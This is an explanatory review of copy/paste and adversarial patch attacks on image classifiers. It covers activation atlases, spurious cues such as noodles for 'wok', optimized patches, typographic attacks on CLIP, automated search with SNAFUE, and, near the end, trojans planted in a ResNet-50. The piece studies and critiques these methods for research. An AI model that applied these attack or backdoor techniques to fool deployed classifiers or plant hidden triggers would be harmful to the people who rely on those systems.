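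Context that appears with an object becomes spurious once a classifier uses it as a feature of the object's class, and harmful if it is enough to make the classifier predict that class when the object is absent. *Spawrious* (2023), a set of test images for this problem, makes the same distinction. Both works point out that people rely on context too.

By these definitions, water is a spurious feature for "fireboat" if the attributions at mixed4d are right, but probably not a harmful one. Water also supports "seashore", "starfish" and many other classes, so a classifier is unlikely to label an empty stretch of sea "fireboat". Jets of water, however, do cause mistakes. Neuhaus and colleagues found that classifiers associate jets with "fireboat" and give that label to photographs of fountains, because more of the training photographs with jets show fireboats. A cue can therefore be relevant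 to a class and still be harmful. Fireboats are built to spray water, so jets are more relevant to the class than the sea is, yet they cause more mistakes.

This definition of harm is too narrow because it covers only cases where the object is absent. A classifier can also fail to recognise an object outside its usual surroundings, such as a cow on a beach, because there is no grass. It could miss a fireboat in dry dock in the same way. Ordinary test photographs will rarely reveal this failure, since almost every picture of a fireboat contains water.

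The effect of water is hard to isolate in later models. *SpurLens* (2025) tested five models that process both images and text, using 32 possible cues that GPT-4 suggested for each class. For "fireboat", the cue with the largest measured effect was "tugboat" in four of the models and "coast guard" in the fifth. Photographs of tugboats nearly always show water, so we can't tell from this result whether the models respond to the other boat, the harbour or the sea.

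Bell and Wang reviewed the research literature and found that very few papers rely on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, differs from what a person would use, or causes social or ethical harm. Water does fairly well on the first three counts because it is relevant, holds in most new photographs, and is a cue people use. Whether it causes harm depends on the application. Mislabeling a boat in dry dock is acceptable in a program that sorts holiday pictures, but not in one that keeps an inventory of emergency vehicles.

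It is reasonable to call water spurious where it outweighs visible evidence of the object. Suppose a photograph of a streetcar on a flooded road would have logits of 9 for "streetcar" and 4 for "fireboat" if the road were dry. The water lowers the "streetcar" logit by 1 and raises the "fireboat" logit by 2, which gives 8 and 6, so the network still classifies the photograph correctly. If a tree hides half of the streetcar, the dry logits might be 6 and 4. The same changes then give 5 and 6, and the network classifies the photograph as a fireboat. The network relies on water equally in both photographs, but this causes an error only in the second. An atlas can suggest that such reliance exists, but only tests on photographs can measure whether the water outweighs the object, because that depends on how much evidence the rest of the photograph supplies.

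### Counting the noodles

Carter and colleagues did not establish why noodles support "wok". They wrote that they suspect the training set contains more images of woks with noodles than of frying pans with noodles. Anyone with the training photographs could check this by counting. If $n_{\text{wok}}$ and $n_{\text{pan}}$ are the numbers of photographs in each class that show noodles, then among those photographs

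$$\log\frac{P(\text{wok}\mid\text{noodles})}{P(\text{frying pan}\mid\text{noodles})} = \log\frac{n_{\text{wok}}}{n_{\text{pan}}}$$

If noodles appeared in 100 photographs of woks and 20 of frying pans, for example, the odds would favour "wok" by five to one, a difference of about 1.6 between the logits. If the two classes differ in size, the comparison has to use the share of photographs in each class that contain noodles.

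Neuhaus and colleagues give a good example of such a count. They found a bird feeder in 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds and part of one in another 15%. Classifiers trained on ImageNet label photographs of feeders without birds as "hummingbird", even when a bee is sitting on the feeder. As with the watermarks on the apples, a network can learn a cue that appears in only a minority of a class's photographs.

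If the code saved the class of each photograph, the atlas's own sample could give a quick estimate. Someone could count how many vectors in the noodle cells come from photographs of woks and how many from photographs of frying pans. The sample has only one position per photograph, so it would miss many photographs in which noodles fill a small area. The ratio of the two counts would still be informative if noodles cover about as much of the picture in both classes.

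*Salient ImageNet* (2021) gives some reason to expect that networks use more than the pan itself to identify a wok. Crowd workers judged one feature that a classifier uses for "wok" to be part of the object and another to be spurious. The paper also reports that a standard ResNet-50 correctly labels only 71% of its own training photographs of woks. The pan's shape leaves enough doubt that the presence of food can easily determine the label.

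If noodles appeared equally often with both kinds of pan in the count, the researchers' explanation would be wrong, and the noodles might be another multi-use feature. Perhaps the detector also responds to shredded vegetables, which could be more common in woks. If noodles were much more common with woks, that would confirm the correlation in the data but not that InceptionV1 learned the cue from it. To show that, someone would have to retrain the network with equal numbers of noodle photographs in the two classes and see whether noodles still made it more likely to choose "wok".

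## Testing what the maps suggest with pasted patches

The attributions on a map are estimates, so they don't prove that a baseball or a bowl of noodles would change the network's classification of a real photograph. To test this, Carter and colleagues picked an icon that lay towards one class of a pair, pasted a picture of something resembling it into a photograph of the other class, and ran the result through InceptionV1.

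Choosing what to paste takes judgement, because an icon is a small synthetic picture that could stand for several things. The label helps to identify it. For example, the round metallic icon supported "steam locomotive", the ball "baseball" and the noodles "carbonara". These are all ImageNet classes, so suitable photographs are easy to find. But someone who read only the label "starfish" on a cell that shows water would mistakenly paste a starfish, when the cue is the sea.

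Let $x$ be the original photograph, $p$ the picture to paste, placed where it should appear, and $m$ a mask that is 1 wherever the picture goes and 0 elsewhere. With $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel, the altered photograph is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

Pasting therefore makes two changes at once. It adds the new object, and it deletes whatever lay underneath. Either change could alter the classification.

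### A locomotive, a baseball and some noodles

Carter and colleagues pasted a patch resembling the metallic icon onto the first photograph, which was labeled "snorkel". The result was consistent with their view that the same detector is used for both locomotives and air tanks.

They then pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the top class to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". They report that the results closely followed the pattern of the earlier example.

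For the last pair, the researchers put an inset of noodles into a photograph of a frying pan. The noodles lowered the "frying pan" score less than the other patches had lowered the original class scores in their photographs. The researchers' explanation is that the noodle icons lay nearer the centre of the map, where the attributions to the two classes differ less. They compare the size of an effect with a position on the map only in this case, and one photograph is not enough to confirm the link. A fuller check would plot each icon's distance from the centre against the change in the two logits after pasting. If the axis is informative, the change should increase with distance.

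The two changes of label in the whale photograph follow from simple arithmetic. Let $z_s$, $z_t$ and $z_o$ be the logits of the source class ("grey whale"), the target class ("great white shark") and the pasted object's own class ("baseball"). Suppose that the patch covers $k$ of the 49 positions at mixed5b, and that each covered position changes these logits by $d_s$, $d_t$ and $d_o$. If the patch helps its own class most and the source class least, the target class wins when

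$$\frac{z_s-z_t}{d_t-d_s} \;<\; k \;<\; \frac{z_t-z_o}{d_o-d_t}$$

In an invented example, the logits are 9 for "grey whale", 7 for "great white shark" and 0 for "baseball", and each position the ball covers changes them by −0.2, 0.8 and 1.8 respectively. The network then classifies the picture as "great white shark" if the ball covers more than two positions but fewer than seven, which is roughly 4% to 14% of the picture. With a smaller ball the classification stays "grey whale", and with a larger one it becomes "baseball". This is only an approximation, because the regions of the photograph that feed neighbouring positions overlap, so a real patch also affects positions it doesn't cover.

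In some photographs, no size of ball produces the answer "great white shark". If the starting logits are 14 for "grey whale" and 5 for "great white shark", the ball would have to cover more than nine positions for the shark logit to exceed the whale logit, but fewer than five for the baseball logit to stay below the shark logit. As the ball grows, the answer changes directly from "grey whale" to "baseball". This may be one reason the patches fail on many images.

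The calculation also shows how much the patch's effect depends on the scene. The logit for "great white shark" starts only slightly below the one for "grey whale" because both animals live in water and have similar shapes, so the baseball only has to make up a small difference. In a photograph of a kitchen, the shark's logit would start so low that the logit for "baseball" would probably exceed it as soon as the patch was added.

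Google's announcement presents the pasted baseball as a test of whether the network confuses red stitching with a shark's open mouth. It is a good test of whether a baseball adds evidence for "great white shark", but it doesn't show that the stitching is responsible, because a baseball is also white, round and brighter than the sea. An experimenter could separate these properties by pasting a ball with the stitching painted out, a flat piece of stitched leather, and a plain white disc of the same size.

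### Ten patches for each pair

A single photograph can be a lucky choice, so Carter and colleagues ran a larger test. For each pair of classes, they tested ten patches, including the one from the first test, on 1,000 ImageNet training photographs of the source class ("snorkel", "grey whale" or "frying pan"), which is most of the training photographs in that class. For comparison, they also pasted in a patch of random noise.

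The patches changed the classification to the target class in about two out of five photographs. This rose to about one in two when the researchers used the most effective size and the most effective of the four corners for each patch.

OpenAI reports that noodles in the corner of the picture fooled the network 45% of the time, and that some other patches designed by people succeeded up to 93% of the time. The text of the atlas article gives only pooled rates, without separate figures for each pair or for the noise. A pooled rate of 40% could come from ten patches that each work moderately well, or from a few very good ones and several that hardly work.

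With 1,000 photographs, chance variation in a rate of 40% is only about three percentage points either way. But for estimating how well such patches work in general, the sample is only ten patches per pair. If their success rates had a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of ten would have a standard error of about eight points, and more photographs wouldn't reduce it.

The noodles are the clearest candidate for a spurious correlation, but OpenAI reports that attacks were often more effective when they exploited detectors that the network uses for more than one thing, as with the baseball. The strongest results are therefore better evidence that the network has multi-use features than that it learned misleading correlations from its training set.

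### Patches made by optimization

Researchers had already fooled classifiers by pasting something conspicuous into a photograph. They had first studied adversarial examples, which change every pixel of one photograph by an amount too small for people to notice. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be invisible and computed a patch that makes a classifier output a chosen class, such as "toaster", in almost any scene.

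To build the patch, a program starts with a blank image and pastes it into photographs at random locations, sizes and angles. After each round it computes how every pixel of the patch should change to make the target class more probable, and adjusts the pixels accordingly. Let $A(p,x,l,t)$ be the photograph $x$ with the patch $p$ pasted at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as a rotation. The finished patch for a target class $\hat{y}$ is

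$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log \Pr\big(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over photographs, transformations and locations. Averaging over photographs keeps the patch from depending on any particular background, and averaging over transformations helps it survive being tilted or seen from further away.

The procedure closely resembles feature visualization, but the patch has to work inside a photograph with other things in it, and its score is the log probability of the target class. The program can also raise this score by lowering the logits of other classes, whereas an icon only has to match its target activation.

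The notebook that Brown, Mané and colleagues released as *Code from Adversarial Patch* takes 500 steps for each network. Its round patches range in diameter from a tenth of the picture's width to the full width, and it rotates them by up to 22.5 degrees in either direction. It uses a few stand-in images because the licence didn't allow the researchers to include the ImageNet photographs from the original experiments.

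Brown and colleagues compared patches optimized on all five of their test networks, on a single network, and on four networks and then tested on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster. They tested each patch size on 400 randomly chosen test images, placing the patches at random locations. The optimized patches were far more effective than the photograph.

The researchers also printed a patch and laid it on a table beside a banana and a notebook. The network VGG16 classified the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence before the patch was added and as "toaster" with 99% confidence afterward. Patches disguised as a tie-dye peace sign remained largely effective. A printed patch also had some effect on a phone app that the researchers had not used during optimization, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture.

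The toaster control is the closest of these tests to what Carter and colleagues did, since it also uses an ordinary picture of an object. It did poorly even though the target class was "toaster", whereas adding a baseball to a photograph can change the network's classification to "great white shark". The difference is probably due to the choice of photographs. The toaster had to outweigh everything else in a random scene, while the baseball only had to change which of two sea animals with similar scores ranked higher.

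### Why reliability depends on the comparison

Carter and colleagues concede that adversarial patches are far more effective and much more reliable than theirs. They give no side-by-side measurement, and in a later benchmark the effectiveness of adversarial patches depended heavily on the conditions. For that benchmark, *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) optimized ten patches on three networks together, one patch for each of ten target classes, including "banana", "sock" and "electric guitar". Each patch measured 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the picture. They then applied the patches, with random shifts and rotations, to 5,000 validation photographs.

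| Patches | Photographs | Network tested | Target class on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people (Carter and colleagues) | Training photographs of one related class | InceptionV1, the network behind the maps | About 40%; about 50% with the best corner and size |
| Optimized (Pintor and colleagues) | Validation photographs of all classes | AlexNet, used in the optimization | 25.6% |
| Optimized (Pintor and colleagues) | Validation photographs of all classes | ResNet18, used in the optimization | 43.1% |
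| Optimized (Pintor and colleagues) | Validation photographs of all classes | SqueezeNet, used in the optimization | 61.0% |
| Optimized (Pintor and colleagues) | Validation photographs of all classes | GoogLeNet, not used in the optimization | 9.0% |

It is unfair to the optimized patches to compare them with the hand-picked ones, which appear more than four times as effective on the same network (GoogLeNet is InceptionV1). The optimized patches had to make the network classify any photograph as a sock or a banana, and no one had adjusted them to this network. The hand-picked patches had an easier task, and Carter and colleagues had chosen them by studying the network.

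A fair comparison would optimize a patch for "great white shark" on InceptionV1 itself and paste it into the same 1,000 photographs of grey whales, at the same sizes and in the same corners as the baseball. The optimized patch would almost certainly outperform the baseball, because the program can adjust every pixel and measure the effect directly. An attacker with access to the network would have this advantage, but the benchmark shows that much of it can disappear when the patch has to work on a different network.

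Carter and colleagues also value their patches because they are "synthesized by humans from their understanding of the model". An optimized patch shows that an attack is possible but gives people little idea of which things the network has confused. With the baseball, people can suggest an explanation and use it to design further tests. If the explanation is right, other photographs of baseballs should work too, and so might other objects with red stitching on white leather.

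The researchers also think their patches attack the network at a higher level of abstraction. The ten patches could support this if they all showed the same kind of object and succeeded at similar rates. If only one photograph of a baseball worked, the cause would more likely be an accidental detail of that photograph.

### What the noise patch rules out

Part of a patch's effect may come from what it hides. If a baseball patch covers the whale's head, the evidence for "grey whale" drops, and "great white shark" may become the top label only because it was already second. A noise patch of the same size in the same position hides just as much, so if the baseball produces "great white shark" far more often than noise does, hiding the whale can't be the whole explanation.

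Noise is less useful as a control for the effect of adding an object. A baseball has an outline, shading and a familiar form, and it probably activates many detectors in later layers that random noise does not. Some of these may lower the score for "grey whale" because man-made things seldom appear in photographs of whales. Pasting in a kettle or a tennis ball might then also make the shark the top prediction.

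Brown and colleagues give a reason to take this worry seriously. They believe that classifiers learn to label a picture by its most conspicuous item, because a training photograph may show several things but has only one correct label. If so, any eye-catching object could make the network stop choosing the original class. But conspicuousness alone should favour the pasted object's own class, not a third class such as "great white shark". The patches often produce the intended target, which is therefore some evidence of a specific effect, though it doesn't show how large that effect is.

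Pasting in unrelated objects about as conspicuous as the baseball could show how much of the effect is specific to baseballs. Suppose the baseball changed the classifier's label from whale to shark in 40% of whale images, unrelated objects did so in 25%, and noise did so in 5%. The baseball's effect would be 35 percentage points larger than that of noise, but only 15 of those points would depend on its being a baseball.

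The count should include only changes to the target class, because almost any patch would seem to succeed if every wrong answer counted. Pintor and colleagues' patches lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy by almost 23 points, from 69.7% to 46.9%, but made the target class the top answer in only 9.0% of photographs. Most of the additional errors must have gone to other classes.

### Corners, training photographs and selection

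Letting each patch take the best corner gives it four chances, which raises the success rate even if position has no systematic effect. If a patch succeeded in 40% of attempts and the four corners gave independent results, at least one of them would succeed in

$$1-(1-0.4)^4 \approx 87\%$$

of photographs. The reported rate is only about 50%, although it includes the choice of the best size as well. The results for different corners must therefore be closely related. Most photographs seem either to change class wherever the patch goes or to resist it everywhere, which fits the idea that the contest between the two classes in the original scene largely decides the outcome.

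The noise patch should also be tried in all four corners. If noise produced the target class in 5% of attempts, trying four corners would raise its success rate to about 19%, assuming the results were independent. Carter and colleagues don't specify in the text whether the noise also got the best corner and size. Someone attacking a network can try every corner and keep whichever works, but fixing one position in advance gives a cleaner measurement of what the network has learned.

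The photographs came from the training set. The network was trained to classify them correctly, so it may be more confident about them than about new photographs, which would make it harder for a patch to change the classification. The success rate could well be higher on new photographs. Brown and colleagues used test images, and Pintor and colleagues used validation photographs that they had not used in the optimization.

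The network may have assigned some of the photographs to the target class before the patch was added. Networks misclassify part of their training set, and woks and frying pans are easy to confuse. Suppose the network classified 100 of 1,000 frying pan photographs as "wok" without the noodles and 400 with them. If the original 100 were among the 400, the noodles changed the classification of 300 of the 900 remaining photographs, or 33% instead of 40%. Carter and colleagues write that the patches "flip" the classification, which presumably means they left out photographs already in the target class, but they don't say so.

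A more serious problem is that the number of failed attempts is unknown. Carter and colleagues emphasise that not every comparison of two classes reveals such patches, and that some icons have less effect than others, or none. But without a count, a reader can't tell whether the three published pairs came from five attempts or from 100. The number of patches tried is also unknown. If the researchers tried many pictures of balls and kept the ten that worked best, those ten would succeed more often on average than a typical picture of a ball.

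The patch tests also covered only one network. A shared detector for stitching and teeth could be an accident of one training run. If a link between noodles and woks comes from the ImageNet photographs, it is more likely to recur in other networks trained on them.

All of the tests were done on a computer, where a pasted baseball has no shadow or reflection in the water and may be an impossible size for its distance. *REAP* (2023), a benchmark that places optimized patches realistically on photographs of more than 14,000 traffic signs, found that success in simpler digital simulations didn't predict how well an attack would work in practice. A real baseball floating near a whale might not change the network's answer. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about practical attacks than about the network, which did misclassify the pictures it received.

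### What a successful patch establishes

Despite these problems, the patches provide evidence that the maps alone can't. Attribution estimates what would happen if an activation changed, while pasting a patch into the photograph lets researchers measure the actual result, including the effects of all the later layers and their nonlinear steps. The baseball on the whale shows that InceptionV1 can classify an image as "great white shark" because of an object unrelated to sharks.

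A pasted patch that changes the label doesn't show that the network relies on the same cue in ordinary photographs. Adding noodles may push the classification of a frying pan towards "wok" even if the network would recognise nearly every wok without them. To measure that reliance, an experimenter would have to replace the noodles in photographs of woks with something neutral, such as bare metal. Replacing an equally large area elsewhere in the same photographs would control for the effect of the editing itself. If replacing the noodles often changed the answer from "wok" to "frying pan", the cue would matter in normal use as well.

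A successful patch also can't show whether the link came from the training photographs or from a shared detector.

### Whether the map guided the choice

Carter and colleagues write that the class activation atlas revealed these patches before they knew to look for them, though they say a different approach would most likely be better for finding such patches systematically. There is no reason to doubt their account of the discovery, but it doesn't establish how much the map contributed, because a person might have guessed some of the cues without it. Anyone asked what belongs in a wok but not in a frying pan could easily suggest noodles. Hardly anyone would suggest a baseball as a way to make a whale look like a shark, so the baseball is much better evidence that the map provided something new.

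A controlled experiment could settle the question by giving people different information and comparing the objects they choose. The experimenters would first draw perhaps 60 pairs at random from the classes that InceptionV1 often confuses, without looking at any maps. They would then ask participants to name five objects for each pair that should push the network from one class to the other. Participants would work under one of these conditions:

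- the combined map of the two classes, with icons and labels;
- the same map with labels but no icons;
- training photographs of both classes and no map;
- a map of two other classes, presented as if it belonged to the pair.

The wrong map would show how well people do when they have something to study but no relevant information. Someone who didn't know which condition an object came from would find several photographs of it and paste them in at a size and position fixed beforehand. For the backgrounds, the experimenters could use ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs (50 per class), which the network hadn't trained on, and keep only those it classified correctly before pasting.

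The experimenters would measure how often a patch changes the network's answer. They would also measure the change in the difference between the two logits, which would be more sensitive because it can detect a patch that moves the network most of the way to the target without changing the top class. They would subtract the average effect of random objects of the same size from each result.

Researchers could also measure how hard it is to find objects that fool the network. For each pair of classes, a program could paste objects from the other 998 classes into photographs of the source class and rank the objects by their effect. With one picture per object and all 50 validation photographs of the source class, this would take only 49,900 runs of the network. A map that led people to the baseball would be valuable if only five objects made the network mistake whales for sharks, but much less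 so if a third of them did.

If people made better choices with the full map than with the training photographs, the map would have shown them something they couldn't easily see in the data. If they chose equally well with the icons removed, most of the benefit would come from the attributions, which a program can list without drawing any pictures.

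## Finding copy/paste attacks with other tools and by automatic search

Later papers use the term "copy/paste attack" for tests like pasting the baseball onto the whale. After 2019, other researchers found such attacks without making activation atlases. Some started from descriptions of single neurons, and others used a program to search large collections of photographs.

### Attacks from descriptions of neurons

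Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes, such as "corridor" or "swimming hole", instead of ImageNet's objects. They described each of the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The formulas draw on 1,105 concepts that people had marked in a separate set of photographs. For each neuron $n$, a program marks the set of pixels $M_n$ where the activation is in the neuron's top 0.5%. It then looks for a formula $L$ that covers the same pixels, scoring each candidate by

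$$\text{IoU}(n,L) = \frac{|M_n \cap L|}{|M_n \cup L|}$$

If the neuron marks 100 pixels, the formula covers 150, and they share 50, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The program begins with single concepts, keeps the ten best formulas, and extends them by one concept at a time.

Allowing ten concepts instead of one raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099, which still leaves most of what the neurons do unexplained. Longer formulas can also correct a misleading label. For example, one neuron that looked like a bullring detector responded to sports fields in general. In a random sample of 128 neurons, Mu and Andreas judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts, like the multi-use features in the atlas article.

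Each neuron in this layer has a known weight for each class, so researchers can use a neuron's formula and a large weight to guess which edits to a photograph will change the network's answer. A neuron for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to "swimming hole". When the researchers coloured the water blue, the answer changed to "grotto", both in this network and in several others trained on the same photographs. A neuron that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room", but only in the original network.

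This comparison between networks, which Carter and colleagues didn't make, suggests that the first link comes from the training photographs and the second from one training run. However, Mu and Andreas show only a few examples and give no success rates. Their formulas can only use concepts that someone has annotated, so the method could not have produced "red stitching" unless the annotations included it.

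Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removed the fixed list of concepts. Their system, MILAN, takes image regions $M$ that excite a neuron and looks for a phrase $s$ that fits them. In the account given by *CoSy* (2024), it scores phrases by weighted pointwise mutual information:

$$\log p(s\mid M) - \lambda \log p(s)$$

The first term increases with the probability that a captioning model assigns to a phrase for these regions. The second lowers the score of common phrases such as "objects", which would suit almost any neuron. The captioning model learned from descriptions that people wrote for the project, which limits how well MILAN works on other kinds of images.

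Hernandez and colleagues also used the descriptions to make a classifier more robust, by deleting neurons sensitive to text that was spuriously correlated with the class labels. Their copy/paste attacks are weaker evidence than the atlas patches, because they designed each attack for a single photograph, while Carter and colleagues tested the atlas patches on 1,000 photographs.

Both methods start with a neuron and identify the classes it affects. Unlike a map of two classes, they offer no direct way to look for an object that changes the classifier's output from one chosen class to another.

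### Written words and CLIP

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learns from images paired with text. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph with a written description of each candidate class and picks the closest match. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) studied CLIP neurons that respond to abstract concepts and described "typographic attacks", in which a written label changes the classification. For example, CLIP classifies an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod. The Decoder reported that the word "pizza" made CLIP classify a dog as a pizza, and that dollar signs over a poodle activated a neuron for finance and led CLIP to classify the image as "piggy bank".

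These are copy/paste attacks that need no photograph of another object. OpenAI attributed the weakness to CLIP's training on images and text together, which explains why the word's meaning matters. An ordinary classifier can also learn to rely on text, but only if the text accompanies the class in the training photographs, as watermarks do with ImageNet's apples.

The choice of candidate labels contributes to the error. If a photograph shows an apple with a note on it that reads "iPod", neither "apple" nor "iPod" alone describes it accurately, but a list with only those two labels offers nothing better. Users reported that rewording the labels made such mistakes much less common. The published demonstrations come from one of the smaller CLIP models, so they don't show how easily written words mislead the models of 2025 and 2026.

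### Patches made with an image generator

Researchers can optimize a patch for any pair of classes, but the result is often hard to describe. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) tried to make such patches easier to describe. Their program adjusts the internal activations of BigGAN, a network that generates realistic images, instead of adjusting pixels. Changing these activations tends to produce shapes and textures rather than fine-grained noise. The program otherwise optimizes a patch much as Brown and colleagues did, but adds a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

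The researchers then looked at the patches and guessed which real objects they resembled. Patches that made a ResNet-50 label bees as flies contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. The network classified one photograph as a bee with 55% confidence. With a traffic light pasted in, it classified the photograph as a fly with 97% confidence. This suggests that the circles did not work only because of some hidden detail of the synthetic patch.

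For three of their four attacks, the researchers limited themselves to ten natural pictures, so readers know how many attempts they made. That number is missing for the atlas patches. But the researchers show only the six photographs, out of 50, in which the target's probability rose most, and they describe the evaluation as a proof of concept.

They also compared their patches with feature visualization as a source of ideas. They optimized images for the output neurons of the two classes in each pair, then looked for the cues their own method had suggested. The images for "fly" showed little that resembled a traffic light. A blue object can make the network label an Indian elephant as an African elephant, but the images for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". According to the researchers, feature visualization shows what is typical of a class, and similar classes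 have much in common. Their patches have to work inside photographs of the source class, so the optimization favours whatever separates the two classes.

This comparison doesn't show that feature-level patches are better than atlases. The baseline was inspired by the atlas article but used a few pictures of output neurons instead of sampled activations and attributions. An atlas of two classes also shows what separates them. And the researchers compared the methods only on cues their own method had already found. A fairer test would also start with cues from atlases and see whether the generated patches suggested them.

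The paper describes an attempt to repair the network on five pairs of classes, including all three from the atlas article. The researchers made 1,024 images for each pair, half of them altered by the attacks, and trained the network to tell the two classes apart. Its accuracy against generated patches rose by 38 percentage points for great white sharks and grey whales, 68 for frying pans and woks, and 69 for scuba divers and snorkels. Testing whether the repair extends to natural objects would require pasting the baseball and the noodles into photographs again.

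### How SNAFUE searches for natural images

A person still had to look at the generated patches and think of a traffic light. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated this step in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022), using a method called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image, here the activations the image produces in the network under attack. The main experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet.

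For each pair of classes, the program generates 30 synthetic patches, much as in the 2021 paper, and keeps the ten most effective. It feeds these ten into the classifier as whole pictures and records the values in the layer just before the logits. It does the same for a collection of natural images from ImageNet and other datasets. The paper gives the collection's size as 265,457 images, but the parts it lists add up to 20,000 fewer.

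Before comparing the two sets, the program reduces the influence of neurons that respond to some of the synthetic patches but not others. Neuron $j$ gets the weight

$$w_j = \max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{s_j}{\mu_j}\right)$$

where $\mu_j$ is the neuron's average value over the ten patches and $s_j$ is the standard deviation. A neuron with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 gets a weight of 0.75. One that responds to only a single patch gets zero. What remains is the pattern that the successful patches share.

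The published description also multiplies each synthetic patch's whole vector by a measure of how well the patch worked. Because the program compares vectors by cosine similarity, which ignores length, this should only remove the least effective patch, whose multiplier is zero.

The program next selects the 300 natural images most similar to any of the synthetic patches, excluding those for which the target class is among the classifier's top ten predictions, because pasting in a picture of the target would reveal nothing new. It then pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 validation photographs of the source class and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most. A pasted image covers about 15% of the photograph.

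Testing every natural image in 50 photographs would take about 13 million runs of the network for each pair. Testing only 300 of them takes 15,000 runs, and the program needs to compute the natural images' embeddings only once. Most of the remaining computation goes into optimizing the synthetic patches.

Casper and colleagues found that making four synthetic patches worked about as well as making 64, probably because the patches for a pair tend to resemble one another. The search therefore takes little computation, but it may find the same weakness repeatedly and miss others. The program also can't find an object that isn't in its collection.

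### The nine earlier attacks

The researchers first applied SNAFUE to all nine successful ImageNet copy/paste attacks they knew of. Three came from the atlas article, three from Hernandez and colleagues, and three from the 2021 paper on feature-level patches. They report that SNAFUE found working patches for all nine without human involvement.

Their success rate is the share of patched photographs that the network assigns to the target class, minus the share it assigned to that class before patching. The subtraction accounts for photographs already assigned to the target class, which the atlas results left ambiguous. The paper gives an average rate for each attack and describes all nine as successes, but it sets no minimum rate for calling a replication successful. For the three attacks from Hernandez and colleagues, SNAFUE used the same single photographs as the original work, so these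 replications don't show that a patch works across a class.

SNAFUE replicated the pairs of classes, but not necessarily the cues. For grey whales and great white sharks, for example, any natural image that produces the shark label counts, whether or not it shows a baseball. The researchers say that most of the cues were similar to the original ones, and that SNAFUE also found new ones. For the atlas pairs, the similar cues are more interesting because SNAFUE attacked a ResNet-18, while the atlases came from InceptionV1, and a cue that works on both networks is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

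### Similar and unrelated classes

In a larger experiment, Casper and colleagues used each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as a source and the five classes the network most often confused with it as targets. They tested ten natural patches for each of the 5,000 resulting pairs. Of these 50,000 patches, 3,451 (6.9%) succeeded at least half the time. At least one patch did so in 963 pairs, or about 19%.

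The 6.9% is the success rate of 50,000 selected patches, the best ten of 300 for each pair, not of randomly chosen photographs. The program also seems to have used the same source photographs to choose the patches and to measure their success, since ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class. This makes the rates somewhat too high, although each test placed the patches at random.

For comparison, the researchers cut patches from the centres of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same proportion. Of these, 10.4% succeeded at least half the time. SNAFUE's patches did so about two thirds as often, which is unsurprising, since a piece of a real printer is more likely to produce the label "printer" than a picture of a cat. The comparison gives a rough idea of how well any natural patch of this size can do, but it doesn't show how much the embeddings helped. To measure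 that, the researchers would have to screen 300 natural images chosen at random and keep the best ten.

In all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one patch fooled the network on at least one photograph. This is a very low standard, since each pair had 500 combinations of patch and photograph and the network already tended to confuse the two classes. The replications need a minimum success rate because almost any pair of similar classes would meet this standard.

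These errors seem to have the same two causes as the atlas examples. Patches of cats make the network label envelopes as cartons, and patches of young children make it label tandem bicycles as tricycles. The researchers attribute these errors to biases in the dataset, as with noodles and woks. Black and white birds lead to the label "killer whale", and red or orange cars lead to "fiddler crab". These two errors seem to come more from visual resemblance, as with the baseball and the shark.

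Other patches are harder to explain. Some that made the classifier label hippopotamuses "Indian elephant" showed African elephants, which the filter for pictures of the target class had missed. The patches for one pair of dog breeds had brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass in common, so a person couldn't tell which of these mattered. The researchers also tried to automate the descriptions by having one model caption the patches and ChatGPT summarize the captions, but this did clearly worse than a person. It identified the cats and the children, but missed the black and white colouring of the birds and found nothing in common among pictures of parallel stripes.

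Unrelated classes were much harder to attack. The researchers paired ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related classes, because a self-driving car that mistakes a pedestrian for an object could cause an accident. Of the 1,000 natural patches for these 100 pairs, about 54% worked on at least one photograph, but only one succeeded at least half the time. The synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half of the photographs, so the network was vulnerable, but the search found almost no natural images that worked as well.

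Even pasting a picture of the target into an unrelated scene may not make the network predict the target, as Brown and colleagues found with the toaster. In the 2021 experiments, Casper and colleagues shrank photographs of randomly chosen target classes and pasted them into random scenes. The network gave the target an average probability of only 0.24%.

### Planting faults and asking people to find them

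None of these experiments shows how many weaknesses a method misses, because no one knows how many the network has. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore planted faults and checked whether interpretability methods helped people find them. The faults were trojans, which make the network give a wrong answer chosen in advance when a particular trigger is present.

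The researchers put 12 trojans into a ResNet-50 by altering a small share of its training images and continuing the training for two rounds. Some triggers work in any photograph, and others work only in photographs of one class. The network's accuracy on ordinary validation photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

| Kind of trigger | What the researchers changed | Triggers | Share of test images on which the trojan worked |
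|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pasted a small picture into 1 in 3,000 images | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92% to 98% |
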